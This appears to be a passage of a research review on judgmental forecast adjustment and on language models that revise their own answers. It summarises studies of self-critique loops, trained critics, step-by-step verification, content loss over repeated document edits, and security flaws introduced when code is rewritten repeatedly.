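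This is surprising because late adjustments ought to be better, since by then the forecaster may know about a new order or a competitor's price cut. But a forecaster who adjusts later hasn't necessarily learned anything new. Someone who updates an election forecast after each new poll may get closer, on average, with every revision, while a planner who keeps looking at the same sales graph will mostly find new ways to interpret it.

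The direction of revisions is a rough test of whether forecasters use new information well. Those who do can't predict which way their next revision will go, because they would already have included any change they could foresee. Over many products, their upward and downward revisions should roughly balance. If adjustments become steadily more positive as the sale approaches, either the earlier forecasts were too low or the forecasters are becoming too optimistic. Optimism is probably at least part of the reason, since the late adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy.

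Even these data cover repeated adjustments over time, not a forecast's path from the planner to the sales department and then to management. Few published studies measure that full chain. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues present 21 new articles but list the refinement of forecasts by interacting forecasters among the topics still missing. Companies that calculate forecast value added may well have the figures, but most of the company results that Gilliland describes come from conference talks and include little detail.

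### Correcting the adjustments

If people's errors are systematic, a further layer of review can improve the forecast even when the reviewers know nothing about the product. In the invented example, the forecast reaches senior management with a bias of +250. If management knew that the sales department exaggerates and cut the forecast by 150 instead of adding 100, with the same random error, the typical error would fall from 274 to 158.

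Software can use past records to correct bias in people's adjustments to forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that applying a debiasing procedure after people had adjusted the forecasts improved them. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, describes a similar result by Brau and colleagues. Their method lets a person adjust the forecast, then detects and corrects the bias in the adjustment. It beat ordinary adjustment and other ways of combining people with software, both in the laboratory and in most cases in the field.

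The correction works less well when people have different reasons for being biased. In *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, Pennings, van Dalen and Rook (2019) studied forecasts that combine the views of people with different roles and incentives. In their experiment, a scheme that explicitly corrected biased contributions reduced bias by only 35%. Sales staff who learn that the software cuts their figures may also inflate them further.

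A simpler remedy is to ask for fewer adjustments. Eric Wilson, who ran forecasting at the mattress company Tempur-Pedic, stopped requiring salespeople to adjust every statistical forecast. Instead, he challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer, and measured whether they did. Gilliland says this reduced frivolous changes but gives no figures for accuracy.

### Language models as the adjusting layer

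Language models can read a promotion calendar or a news report and adjust a forecast accordingly, which makes them candidates for the planner's job. Early results were unimpressive. Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru gave retail forecasting tasks to 123 people and five models in *Human vs Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 and Bing did about as well as the people, while GPT-3.5, Bard and Llama 2 did worse. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions, when outside information should matter most. Starting from a better statistical forecast did not consistently help either group.

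In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at the travel company Trip.com. It did far better on one hard case, daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route around the Spring Festival holiday. TimesFM, a general forecasting model, produced the first forecast from past sales. A language model then looked up holidays and earlier years' sales and revised the forecast. The table shows the average percentage error, with Prophet, a forecasting program that had holiday information, for comparison.

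| Forecast | All 23 days | Nine-day holiday |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM alone | 131% | 263% |
| Prophet with holiday information | 83% | 156% |
| TimesFM revised by the language model | 22% | 33% |

Ticket sales fell sharply over the holiday, but TimesFM forecast that they would stay at their pre-holiday level. The language model adjusted the forecast for the days leading up to the holiday and for the holiday itself, basing both changes on the same point in the previous year's lunar calendar. This case meets the condition above because the event was large, the model had good information about it, and the first forecast had missed it.

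Some of the gain came from knowing about the holiday rather than from the language model's judgement. Prophet also had that information, and it cut the error from 131% to 83%. The further fall from 83% to 22% is therefore a better guide to what the language model added, though Prophet is also a different forecasting method. The revised forecast was also more accurate on ordinary days. The published averages imply an error of about 16% on the 14 days before the holiday, compared with 46% for TimesFM. But these results cover one holiday on one route, and all the paper's case studies use that route.

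The system also prevents the model from altering past sales or overwriting the original forecast, and requires it to make each change as a defined operation, such as multiplying the forecast for a range of dates by a factor. A log records every change and the evidence for it. This makes it possible to calculate later how much each revision improved or worsened the forecast, and the system stores the lessons for future forecasts. Few of the companies in the human studies could have made this calculation. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said that they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four that the researchers observed did so effectively.

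Models, like people, can over-adjust when they have no useful new information, including when they revise their own answers. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) had models repeatedly decide how much stock to order before they knew the demand. Although this is an ordering task rather than a forecasting one, it shows how models respond to a recent error. In one setting, GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand in 82.5% of cases after the smallest errors and in every case after the largest. Human participants left their orders unchanged more than 60% of the time, even after large errors. GPT-4 and a small Llama model also made disproportionately large changes after small errors. When demand varies randomly around a steady level, such changes are only responses to noise.

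Some models may also misunderstand what the new information implies. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), people judged models' explanations of how context should affect a forecast. Larger Llama models gave correct explanations 75% of the time, and the smallest did so 22% of the time. These figures come from only 60 explanations across seven models. A model that explains the direction correctly can also still get the size of the change wrong.

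A model can also review forecasts without changing them. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) shows a language model a graph of past sales or other data with a forecast attached and asks whether the forecast looks plausible. On real data, the forecasts the model flagged had significantly larger errors than the rest. A company could use this to send planners only the doubtful forecasts, which would give them fewer chances to tinker with good ones. But a graph can show only whether a forecast fits the past, so a forecast that ignores a promotion starting next week may still look plausible.

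## Language models revising answers with and without outside evidence

A language model that adjusts a forecast usually has new information to use, such as a holiday calendar, but one that revises its own answer often has only the question and that answer. Revising its own output without outside evidence, or self-revision, is the easiest review layer to add because it takes only another prompt.

### How a critique-and-revise loop works

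A typical loop has four steps.

1. **Draft:** the model receives the task and writes an answer.
2. **Critique:** the model receives the task and the draft, and lists the draft's faults.
3. **Revision:** the model receives the task, the draft and the critique, and writes a new version.
4. **Repeat:** the new version becomes the draft. The loop ends when the critique finds no more faults or after a set number of rounds.

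One model can do all of this, or a second model can write the critique. Simpler versions skip the separate critique and ask the model to reconsider its answer.

To correct a wrong answer, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the fault and write something better. It also has to leave right answers alone, which is harder if it rewrites everything. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, found that models that regenerated a whole response often left out parts that had been fine. Park's system therefore changes only the faulty parts. Even so, when the model evaluated its own work, the final version scored higher than the first in only 11,686 of 30,000 cases (39%).

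Researchers disagreed early on about whether language models can improve their own answers without outside feedback. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues reported that models improved their code, mathematics and other work by following their own feedback. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Part of the disagreement came from differences in the tests. Xi, Huang and colleagues point out in *Critique-RL* (2025) that many early methods used an answer key or an external tool to determine which answers were wrong. The model then revised only those answers, so it had no chance to spoil the right ones.

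### People and models under the same conditions

In July 2026, Tao and colleagues published an experiment in which people and models both answered questions and then revised answers. When revising, they saw the question again with an earlier answer and a short explanation of it, and could keep or change the answer. The earlier answer was sometimes the reviser's own and sometimes came from another person or model. Revisers received no other information.

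Five models and about 10 to 15 non-expert annotators per task took part. They guessed the rating from 1 to 10 that went with each of 908 film reviews, chose which of four explanations led to a given answer for 709 mathematics questions, and answered 250 questions about the order of events. The table shows their results before and after revision, measured by average squared error for the film ratings (lower is better) and by accuracy for the other two tasks.

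| Reviser | Film ratings (error) | Mathematics | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
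| People (average) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. The models' film ratings all got worse, and their other results hardly changed.

Tao's comparison of revised answers with fresh ones found no significant gain from revision on mathematics, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 2.0 points worse by revising. Revised film ratings were significantly worse than fresh ones for all five models. On the order of events, the same model did 1.8 points better by revising, while the other four showed no significant difference. The researchers write that no model gained significantly from revision, but their own results include this one small gain. They report no such comparison for people, so part of the human improvement may come from having a second try.

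The instructions caused some of the damage to the film ratings. The team presented the earlier rating as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the team instead told models to change a rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the damage shrank but did not disappear.

The experiment also paired revisers with answers from different sources. For each pair, Tao's team subtracted the share of harmful revisions from the share of helpful ones. People's revisions almost never did net harm, whatever the source of the first answer. People even improved the models' film ratings, which were already better than the people's own first attempts.

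Models nearly always made other models' film ratings worse but mostly improved people's. The researchers attribute this to people's first ratings being further off, so moving them towards the model's usual rating tended to help. On the mathematics questions, only DeepSeek-R1, by far the most accurate model, improved answers from most sources. Each model seemed to pull answers towards its own standard, which fits the idea of a settling level.

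GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 went through up to five rounds of revision on the mathematics questions, but the gains from self-revision stopped immediately. Showing a model another model's answer helped only when the other model was stronger, and only in the first round, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

Most of these models were old by 2026. The paper's appendix adds results for two newer ones on the mathematics questions, with five runs each. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% after revision, and GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1%. The first drop is small enough to be chance, but neither model's score improved when it revised its own answers.

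### Can a second look find anything new?

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument about information. A model produces its first answer from the question, its training and some randomness. Someone who already has the question and the model therefore learns nothing more about the right answer by seeing what the model happened to write. In symbols,

I(right answer; first answer | question) = 0

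where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model reads a film review and guesses a rating of 7, that 7 contains no evidence about the real rating that wasn't already in the review. By this argument, a model that rereads its own answer has nothing to correct it with.

The argument is sound for missing facts, since a model can't learn last month's sales by rereading its draft. But it leaves out the work needed to get from a question to its answer. A mathematics problem already determines its solution, and a second pass can supply more of the computation needed to find it. For example, a model may need many attempts to find the factors of 8,051, but if a draft proposes 83 and 97, the model can confirm them with one multiplication.

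The human results also count against the argument, because people improved their own answers without outside evidence. A lack of new information therefore cannot be the whole reason that the models failed to improve theirs.

The format of the test may be another reason, because the models had to answer first and then explain in one or two sentences. Most of them don't reason before responding, so they had to give their second answer before writing any new reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 does reason first, though, and it still gained almost nothing.

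More recently, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, had four models solve 170 competition problems and then revise their solutions by several methods. Three rounds of one method, Self-Refine, raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3% without any tools. Models can therefore find mistakes they missed the first time, at least in long mathematical solutions.

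These models ran with their reasoning modes off, so their first answers probably contained errors they could have caught before answering. Reasoning models do some of this checking in the first pass. In *RefineBench*, DeepSeek-R1 often checked its steps while writing its first answer. In later rounds, its reasoning was 69.7% shorter and it did much less checking. On one problem about balls thrown into boxes, it concluded by the third round that its solution was complete. Fewer than one in ten of its answers met every requirement, so most still needed changes.

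### How often models fix and spoil their answers

The effect of self-revision varies so much between models and tasks that no single pair of recovery and harm rates describes it. In September 2026, Zhang published results for 29 models with downloadable weights on the yes-or-no questions and school mathematics described earlier, and on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test: 20 of 28 on the yes-or-no questions, but only 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

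The table shows four combinations in which revision helped.

| Model and test | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, yes-or-no questions | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |

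Three of these are reasoning models, so extra checking can still help a model that has already reasoned about its answer. The OLMo model was the closest to its break-even point. Its gain would have become a loss if its harm rate had been 5% instead of 1.4%.

Zhang also tested five revision prompts on the yes-or-no questions, using 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy. Accuracy fell least when the prompt told the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Prompts that encouraged switching more strongly led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

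A cautious enough rule for revising answers prevents harm but can also prevent any benefit. On school mathematics, OLMo-3-7B had to output an explicit verdict on whether to keep or change each answer, and the system kept the original when the verdict was unclear. The system kept 1,301 of 1,319 answers, and the same 533 were correct before and after review.

Unreadable answers may also have distorted some scores, such as Qwen3-4B's on school mathematics, which fell from only 10.2% to 3.9%. Zhang had the paired records needed to check the results in detail for only two of the 82 combinations, so the broad variation is more reliable than any single rate.

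### Naming the fault makes most of the difference

*RefineBench* separates the ability to find a fault from the ability to fix one. It contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from mathematics to law, averaging about ten yes-or-no requirements each. A model passes a problem only if GPT-4.1 judges that its answer meets every requirement. The researchers gave 34 models up to five attempts at each problem, including the first draft.

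In self-revision, the models received no feedback and could stop when they judged their answer good enough. In guided revision, they were told after each attempt which requirements they had failed. The researchers also gave two models the full list of requirements without saying which ones their answers had failed. The table shows the share of problems these two models passed on the first and fifth attempts.

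| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 29.5% → 31.3% | 4.7% → 4.6% |
| All the requirements | 29.5% → 75.8% | 4.7% → 48.2% |
| The requirements it had failed | 29.5% → 94.7% | 4.7% → 69.7% |

Other strong models showed the same gap. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 20.8% without feedback and to 98.4% with it. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1% without feedback, but reached only 79.0% with it. The smallest models could not make full use of the feedback, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 30.1%.

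The researchers conclude that models can often fix a fault but struggle to find it. This is largely convincing, but the models received unusually good guidance. It came from the list the judge used for scoring, and the researchers had built most of these lists from reference answers. A requirement could therefore reveal part of the expected answer or direct the model to a point that the question never mentioned. A manager who returns a report for revision rarely knows every criterion it will be judged on.

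Incomplete guidance is closer to ordinary review. When the models were told about only half the requirements, they addressed those accurately but still struggled with the rest. A reviewer who names three of a report's six faults should therefore not expect the model to find the other three.

Self-revision was weak on average, but it helped some models in some subjects. On law questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while both improved little in mathematics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern.

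Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps much less than naming the fault. Tao and colleagues tried this on their mathematics questions, without revealing the right choice. Each question had four options, so a model that dropped its first answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, no better than guessing. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17%, so they must often have repeated the answer they had just been told was wrong.

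The same signal was much better at protecting right answers. Models told their answer was correct kept it at least 97% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.5% with the signal, up from 79.1% with ordinary self-revision. So a checker can make revision safer even if it can only mark answers right or wrong and can't suggest fixes.

Models have some ability to detect their own errors. In ordinary self-revision on these questions, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But they often replaced one wrong answer with another, and most of their first answers were right. On the film ratings, where they were far less able to detect errors, the ratio was about 0.9 to 1.6.

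### Training a critic

If models struggle to find faults, one remedy is to train a model to do it. Xi and colleagues used two models, an actor that solved mathematics problems and a critic that commented on the solutions. The actor then revised its solutions, and the critic earned a reward that depended on the result. Both started from the same base model, so the critic was not simply a stronger model correcting a weaker one.

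When the critic was rewarded for a correct final answer, it became too cautious, learning to protect right answers but not getting much better at correcting wrong ones. When it earned 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right one, it became too aggressive, fixing more errors but still changing right answers to wrong ones. Neither reward made the critic good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

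Xi's team trained a critic model in two stages. It first learned to judge whether a solution was right, then to give comments that led to better revisions without getting worse at judging solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved 45.7% of problems without a critic, 51.8% with a critic trained only on examples of critiques, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic also judged solutions correctly 85.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the critic trained only on examples.

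A poorly trained critic can be worse than no critic. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the example-trained critic lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.5%, while the two-stage critic raised it to 65.8%. The two-stage critic also helped on problems from outside the training sets, raising accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on one set of simple word problems but by only two points on a harder set of theorem questions.

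A smaller model kept improving over several rounds of critique and revision when the critiques came from a trained critic. This is consistent with the information argument. Although the critic receives no new facts about the problem, its training used answer keys, so it learned what right and wrong solutions look like.

A critic model can also learn from tasks that have no answer key. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had one model write several revisions in response to each critique and another compare each revision with the draft. The critic's reward was the share of revisions judged better than the draft, with ties counting as half, so a critique that sounded impressive but led to no improvement received little reward.

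The training covered conversation, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. When Llama-2-7B served as the critic, GPT-4 preferred the revision over the draft in 70.8% of cases before this training and 81.1% after it, again counting ties as half. Training the same critic on a judge's preferences between critiques reached only 72.3%. Models revising without a separate critic scored 72.6%.

These results are good evidence that critics should learn from the revisions they produce, but both studies used small models that are now old. Yu's team also relied mainly on LLM judges, which have known biases, whereas Xi's team used mathematics problems with definite answers.

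### Checking one step at a time

Another remedy is to check a solution step by step instead of asking for general criticism. AGPV, the main method in Zou and colleagues' study, breaks a solution into a series of claims and checks them in order, running a short program when one needs a calculation. When a claim fails, it stops, describes the error and has the model redo the solution from that point. If a problem asks for every solution, the method also checks that none is missing.

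In one problem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours multiply to more than 20. It answered 28. A checking program listed every valid arrangement and found 56. The model had wrongly ruled out putting 6 next to 1, and it corrected the argument once it had the information that its count was too low.

The study compared AGPV with Self-Refine and with ProgCo-Py, which uses programs mainly to check the final answer. All three methods started with the same set of solutions from four models, and 42.2% of those solutions were correct.

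| Method | Recovery rate | Harm rate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 17.3% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 48.4% | 50.3% |
| ProgCo-Py | 13.2% | 1.0% | 46.8% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| AGPV | 38.7% | 1.7% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 63.8% |

AGPV fixed 152 of the 393 wrong solutions and spoiled 5 of the 287 right ones. ProgCo-Py also had access to programs, so that access can't explain all of AGPV's advantage. Finding the first faulty step seems to matter as well, although the study did not test this separately. Most of AGPV's gain came in the first round, but later rounds continued to help.

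AGPV also uses more tokens (words or pieces of words) than Self-Refine. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it used about 89,000 per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine. When the researchers limited both methods to 40,000 tokens after the first answer, Self-Refine led 59.4% to 54.7%. With a limit of 90,000, AGPV led 65.9% to 61.8%.

AGPV sometimes accepted wrong answers. About a quarter of the solutions it accepted without changes were wrong. In one case, Qwen3.6-35B had to find every possible remainder when a certain formula's value is divided by 32. The checker tried the whole numbers from 1 to 50 and added the missing remainders it found. In the next round, it tried the same 50 numbers, found nothing new and accepted the answer, although trying 51 would have revealed another missing remainder.

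Program code often comes with tests. If a loop revises only programs that fail them, the harm rate is zero as measured by the tests. Without that restriction, a model can break working programs, as Llama 3.2 did in Reitich's experiment. A failed test also indicates where to start a repair, but not how to make it, and the models in Zhang and Kothari's study still struggled with programs that ran too slowly.

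### Critics who cut needed content

Reports and plans rarely have tests, so a critic's instructions largely determine what counts as a fault. *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, June 2026) tested a system in which DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote technical documents and two other models reviewed them in parallel. One reviewer had instructions to play devil's advocate and challenge design decisions, and the other had to find ways the proposal could fail. If the writer rejected a suggestion, another model settled the dispute. The process ran for two rounds.

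Across five types of task, the average score rose from 23.8 to 26.2 out of 50. Scores rose most on security audits, by 27.6%, but fell by 7.5% on requirements analysis, which has to cover everything a system needs. Completeness scores for requirements analysis fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10, and the documents became 17% shorter on average. One suggestion was to cut a module for analysing public sentiment in real time, though the researchers considered the module necessary.

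Review could plausibly do harm this way, because a critic looking for excess will find some in almost any document. Imagining an attack can help a security audit, but every wrong deletion makes a list of requirements worse. The reviewers also saw only the first 3,000 characters of each document, so they may have misjudged sections whose purpose became clear later.

But the experiment is small, with five runs for each combination of task and system, and the fall on requirements analysis could partly be chance. The judges were also not independent, since the main one was the model that had written the documents and the second was one of the reviewers. By the second judge's scores, the overall gain was only 2.7% and not statistically significant. The study also doesn't show what the second reviewer added, because the simpler version with one reviewer, which gained 3.8%, ran for only one round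 and adopted every suggestion automatically.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling the first reviewer to look for missing requirements instead of challenging existing ones. This narrowed the gap, but the reviewed documents still scored lower than the originals.

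## What happens when models edit the same document many times

The revision loops in the previous section ran for five rounds at most. In longer chains, a text may settle into a form that the model barely changes, or it may keep losing content. Which of these happens depends largely on the instructions the model gets in each round.

### Polishing soon stops changing the text

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times each. In every round, the model received the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract, with instructions to make the text clearer and more concise while preserving every claim, method, result and number.

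The researchers measured how much each round changed with the normalised edit distance:

distance = single-character changes needed to turn one version into the next / length of the longer version

A distance of 0.06 means a change of about 6 characters in every 100. The team ran the experiment at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At temperature zero, where the model nearly always picks the likeliest word, the average distance fell from 0.059 in the first round to 0.0003 in the tenth. At the default temperature, the averages closely followed an exponential curve:

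distance ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

Here t is 0 for the first round, 1 for the second, and so on. The first term shrinks by about 60% each round. The second is constant and represents rewording of 0.7% of the text every round. The changes clearly shrink fast, but the good fit is little evidence of why, because a curve with three adjustable constants will fit almost any ten smoothly falling numbers.

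Wu's team called an abstract stable once two rounds in a row each changed the text by less than 2% and the word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts became stable, after an average of 2.4 rounds at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature zero. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 also became stable, although the first round changed them slightly more than the newer ones. One possible reason is that some of the newer abstracts had already been polished with a language model.

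The model sometimes resumed editing after a round without changes. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts went through at least one such round, but 44% still changed in the tenth round.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten of the abstracts, and chose the tenth revision as the best every time. On a five-point scale, the average clarity score rose from 4.0 for the original to 4.7 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth. The average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0. All three versions got full marks for technical accuracy.

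These scores come from the temperature-zero runs, in which most abstracts hardly changed after the first round or two, so it is a little odd that the judge rated the tenth revision much higher for style than the first. A few well-chosen cuts could explain the difference, or the judge may have favored whichever version came last. Ten abstracts scored by one model judge are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

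A text can also become stable without getting better. Suppose the first revision of an abstract shortens "improves accuracy on small datasets" to "improves accuracy". The next round starts from the shorter sentence, which reads well, and nothing in the prompt shows that a condition is missing. The abstract would then count as stable for the remaining rounds while still containing the overstated claim.

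### Restructuring keeps losing content

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that damage accumulates when models make larger changes. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to sheet music.

The test uses round trips, in which a model makes a change to a document and then undoes it in a separate session. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges those files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a correct answer for each edit.

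A program for each kind of document compares the content of the restored version with the original. In a recipe, for instance, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. Each document went through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The table shows the average score out of 100 for six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
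|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Results from the first round trip poorly predicted later results. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had equal scores after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

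Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 on it after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues connect this to training, since developers can automatically reward a model for correct work in domains such as programming.

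A single document usually degrades in sudden drops, even though the averages decline gradually. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had had at least one such drop. A document might therefore come through several edits almost intact and then lose a tenth or more of its content in one round trip.

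The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Most of the damage from weaker models such as GPT-4o was missing content. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three quarters of the damage was content that was still there but wrong. Wrong content is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length.

When Laban's team gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by an average of 6 points. A program can move a thousand ledger entries without retyping them, but the models often rewrote files themselves instead. Working with tools also gave them two to five times as much text to read. The researchers had also left out tasks that a short program could do alone.

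### Why the loss slows down

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 after one round trip and 80.9 after ten. If every round trip had removed the same share of what remained as the first did, the score after ten would have been about 72 (0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72), so later round trips did less damage on average.

The calculation is nearly right for the first 12 edits, giving 82.3 compared with a measured score of 83.9. The gap widened after that, and the model's score fell by only 0.3 points over the last four edits.

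Repetition probably explains much of the slowdown. Most documents came with fewer than ten different tasks, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones. The researchers tested the effect of repetition by having four GPT models repeat a single task for all ten round trips. GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.0 after the first round trip to 87.1 after the last. When the tasks varied, it fell from 94.7 to 66.9 on the same documents. New kinds of edit evidently cause most of the loss, so the published scores would probably have been lower if none of the 20 edits had been repeats.

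Some documents may also be more fragile than others. Suppose a fifth of them lose 16% of their remaining content on every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average score is 96.8 after one round trip, the same as Gemini's, and 83.5 after ten. The average falls more slowly with each round trip because the fragile documents have less content left to lose.

The frequency of large failures is consistent with this. In the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a large failure. If that risk had been the same for every document and every round trip, 49% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but 38% did. Repeated tasks could also produce this shortfall, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

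GPT-5.4's score kept falling when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, from 72.9 after 20 edits to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100.

### What separates the two outcomes

Wu's team gave the model the same instruction every time, and a text can eventually satisfy it. Once an abstract is clear and concise, the best response is to leave it alone, and GPT-5.5 mostly did. In Laban's tasks, each new instruction requires the model to take the ledger apart or convert it, however good it already is, which creates another chance to make a mistake.

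Later edits in DELEGATE-52 also have almost no way to correct errors from earlier ones. If the model copies an expense of $240 as $420 while splitting the ledger, the session that merges the files is given only the $420 figure. The recovery rate in the earlier formula is therefore close to zero, and so is the settling level, which means a lower harm rate only slows the decline.

The experiment with a single repeated task falls between the two. The model still has to transform the whole document each time, but the task causes most of its damage in the first few rounds and much less after that.

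Ordinary review is closer to Wu's experiment than to Laban's. A reviewer who corrects six sentences in a report leaves the rest untouched, whereas DELEGATE-52 is a series of demanding transformations with nobody checking in between. Its scores measure how well content survives an edit and its reversal, so a clumsy edit that is easy to reverse can still score well. The test doesn't show that 20 rounds of proofreading would destroy a quarter of a report.

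In May 2026, Laban's team made a similar point in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and argues that commercial systems can limit the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, so it has an interest in this reading, and the note gives no figures for how much these measures help. But the simple tools in the experiment were clearly not the best available.

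Still, some reviewers ask for this kind of work. A manager might want the market report reorganised by region, with all prices in euros and the background moved to an appendix. If a model makes each of these changes by rewriting the whole document, the chain of edits begins to resemble those in DELEGATE-52.

The risk is greater for long documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. After two edits, the gap between them was only about 7 points. Irrelevant material adds to the damage. The models normally received related documents that they didn't need for the task, and removing these raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

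The number of changes may matter less than how closely the parts of a document depend on one another. *DocOps* (2026), another test of models that edit office files, compared several file formats at increasing levels of difficulty. Excel files had the highest pass rate at the easiest level and the lowest at the hardest. In a spreadsheet, moving one column can break formulas elsewhere, so a model has to keep track of more than the cells it is editing.

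Newer models will probably lose less. In Laban's test, the final score was 14.7 for GPT-4o and 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the versions tested were released 16 months apart.

### Security flaws in rewritten code

Python did well in DELEGATE-52 because the models only had to preserve it. Asking a model to improve code gives it more freedom, and flaws can then build up.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten short C and Java programs that had no known security flaws. They had GPT-4o rewrite each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, then looked for flaws with automatic tools and by hand.

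| What the prompts asked for | Flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Speed or lower memory use | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Even the prompts that asked for better security led to an average of 3.8 flaws per program over the ten rounds. GPT-4o sometimes replaced a standard encryption function with one of its own, or added layers of protection that did not work together properly. About 27% of these security rounds made the code safer overall, mostly in the first three rounds, but later rounds more than cancelled the gains.

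One database program became insecure when GPT-4o was repeatedly asked only to improve it. The original kept the text that users typed separate from the commands it sent to the database, so users could not insert commands of their own. By the second round, GPT-4o had removed this protection while simplifying the code. By the fourth, the program was building its commands by joining pieces of text, which is the standard way that programs come to let users insert commands.

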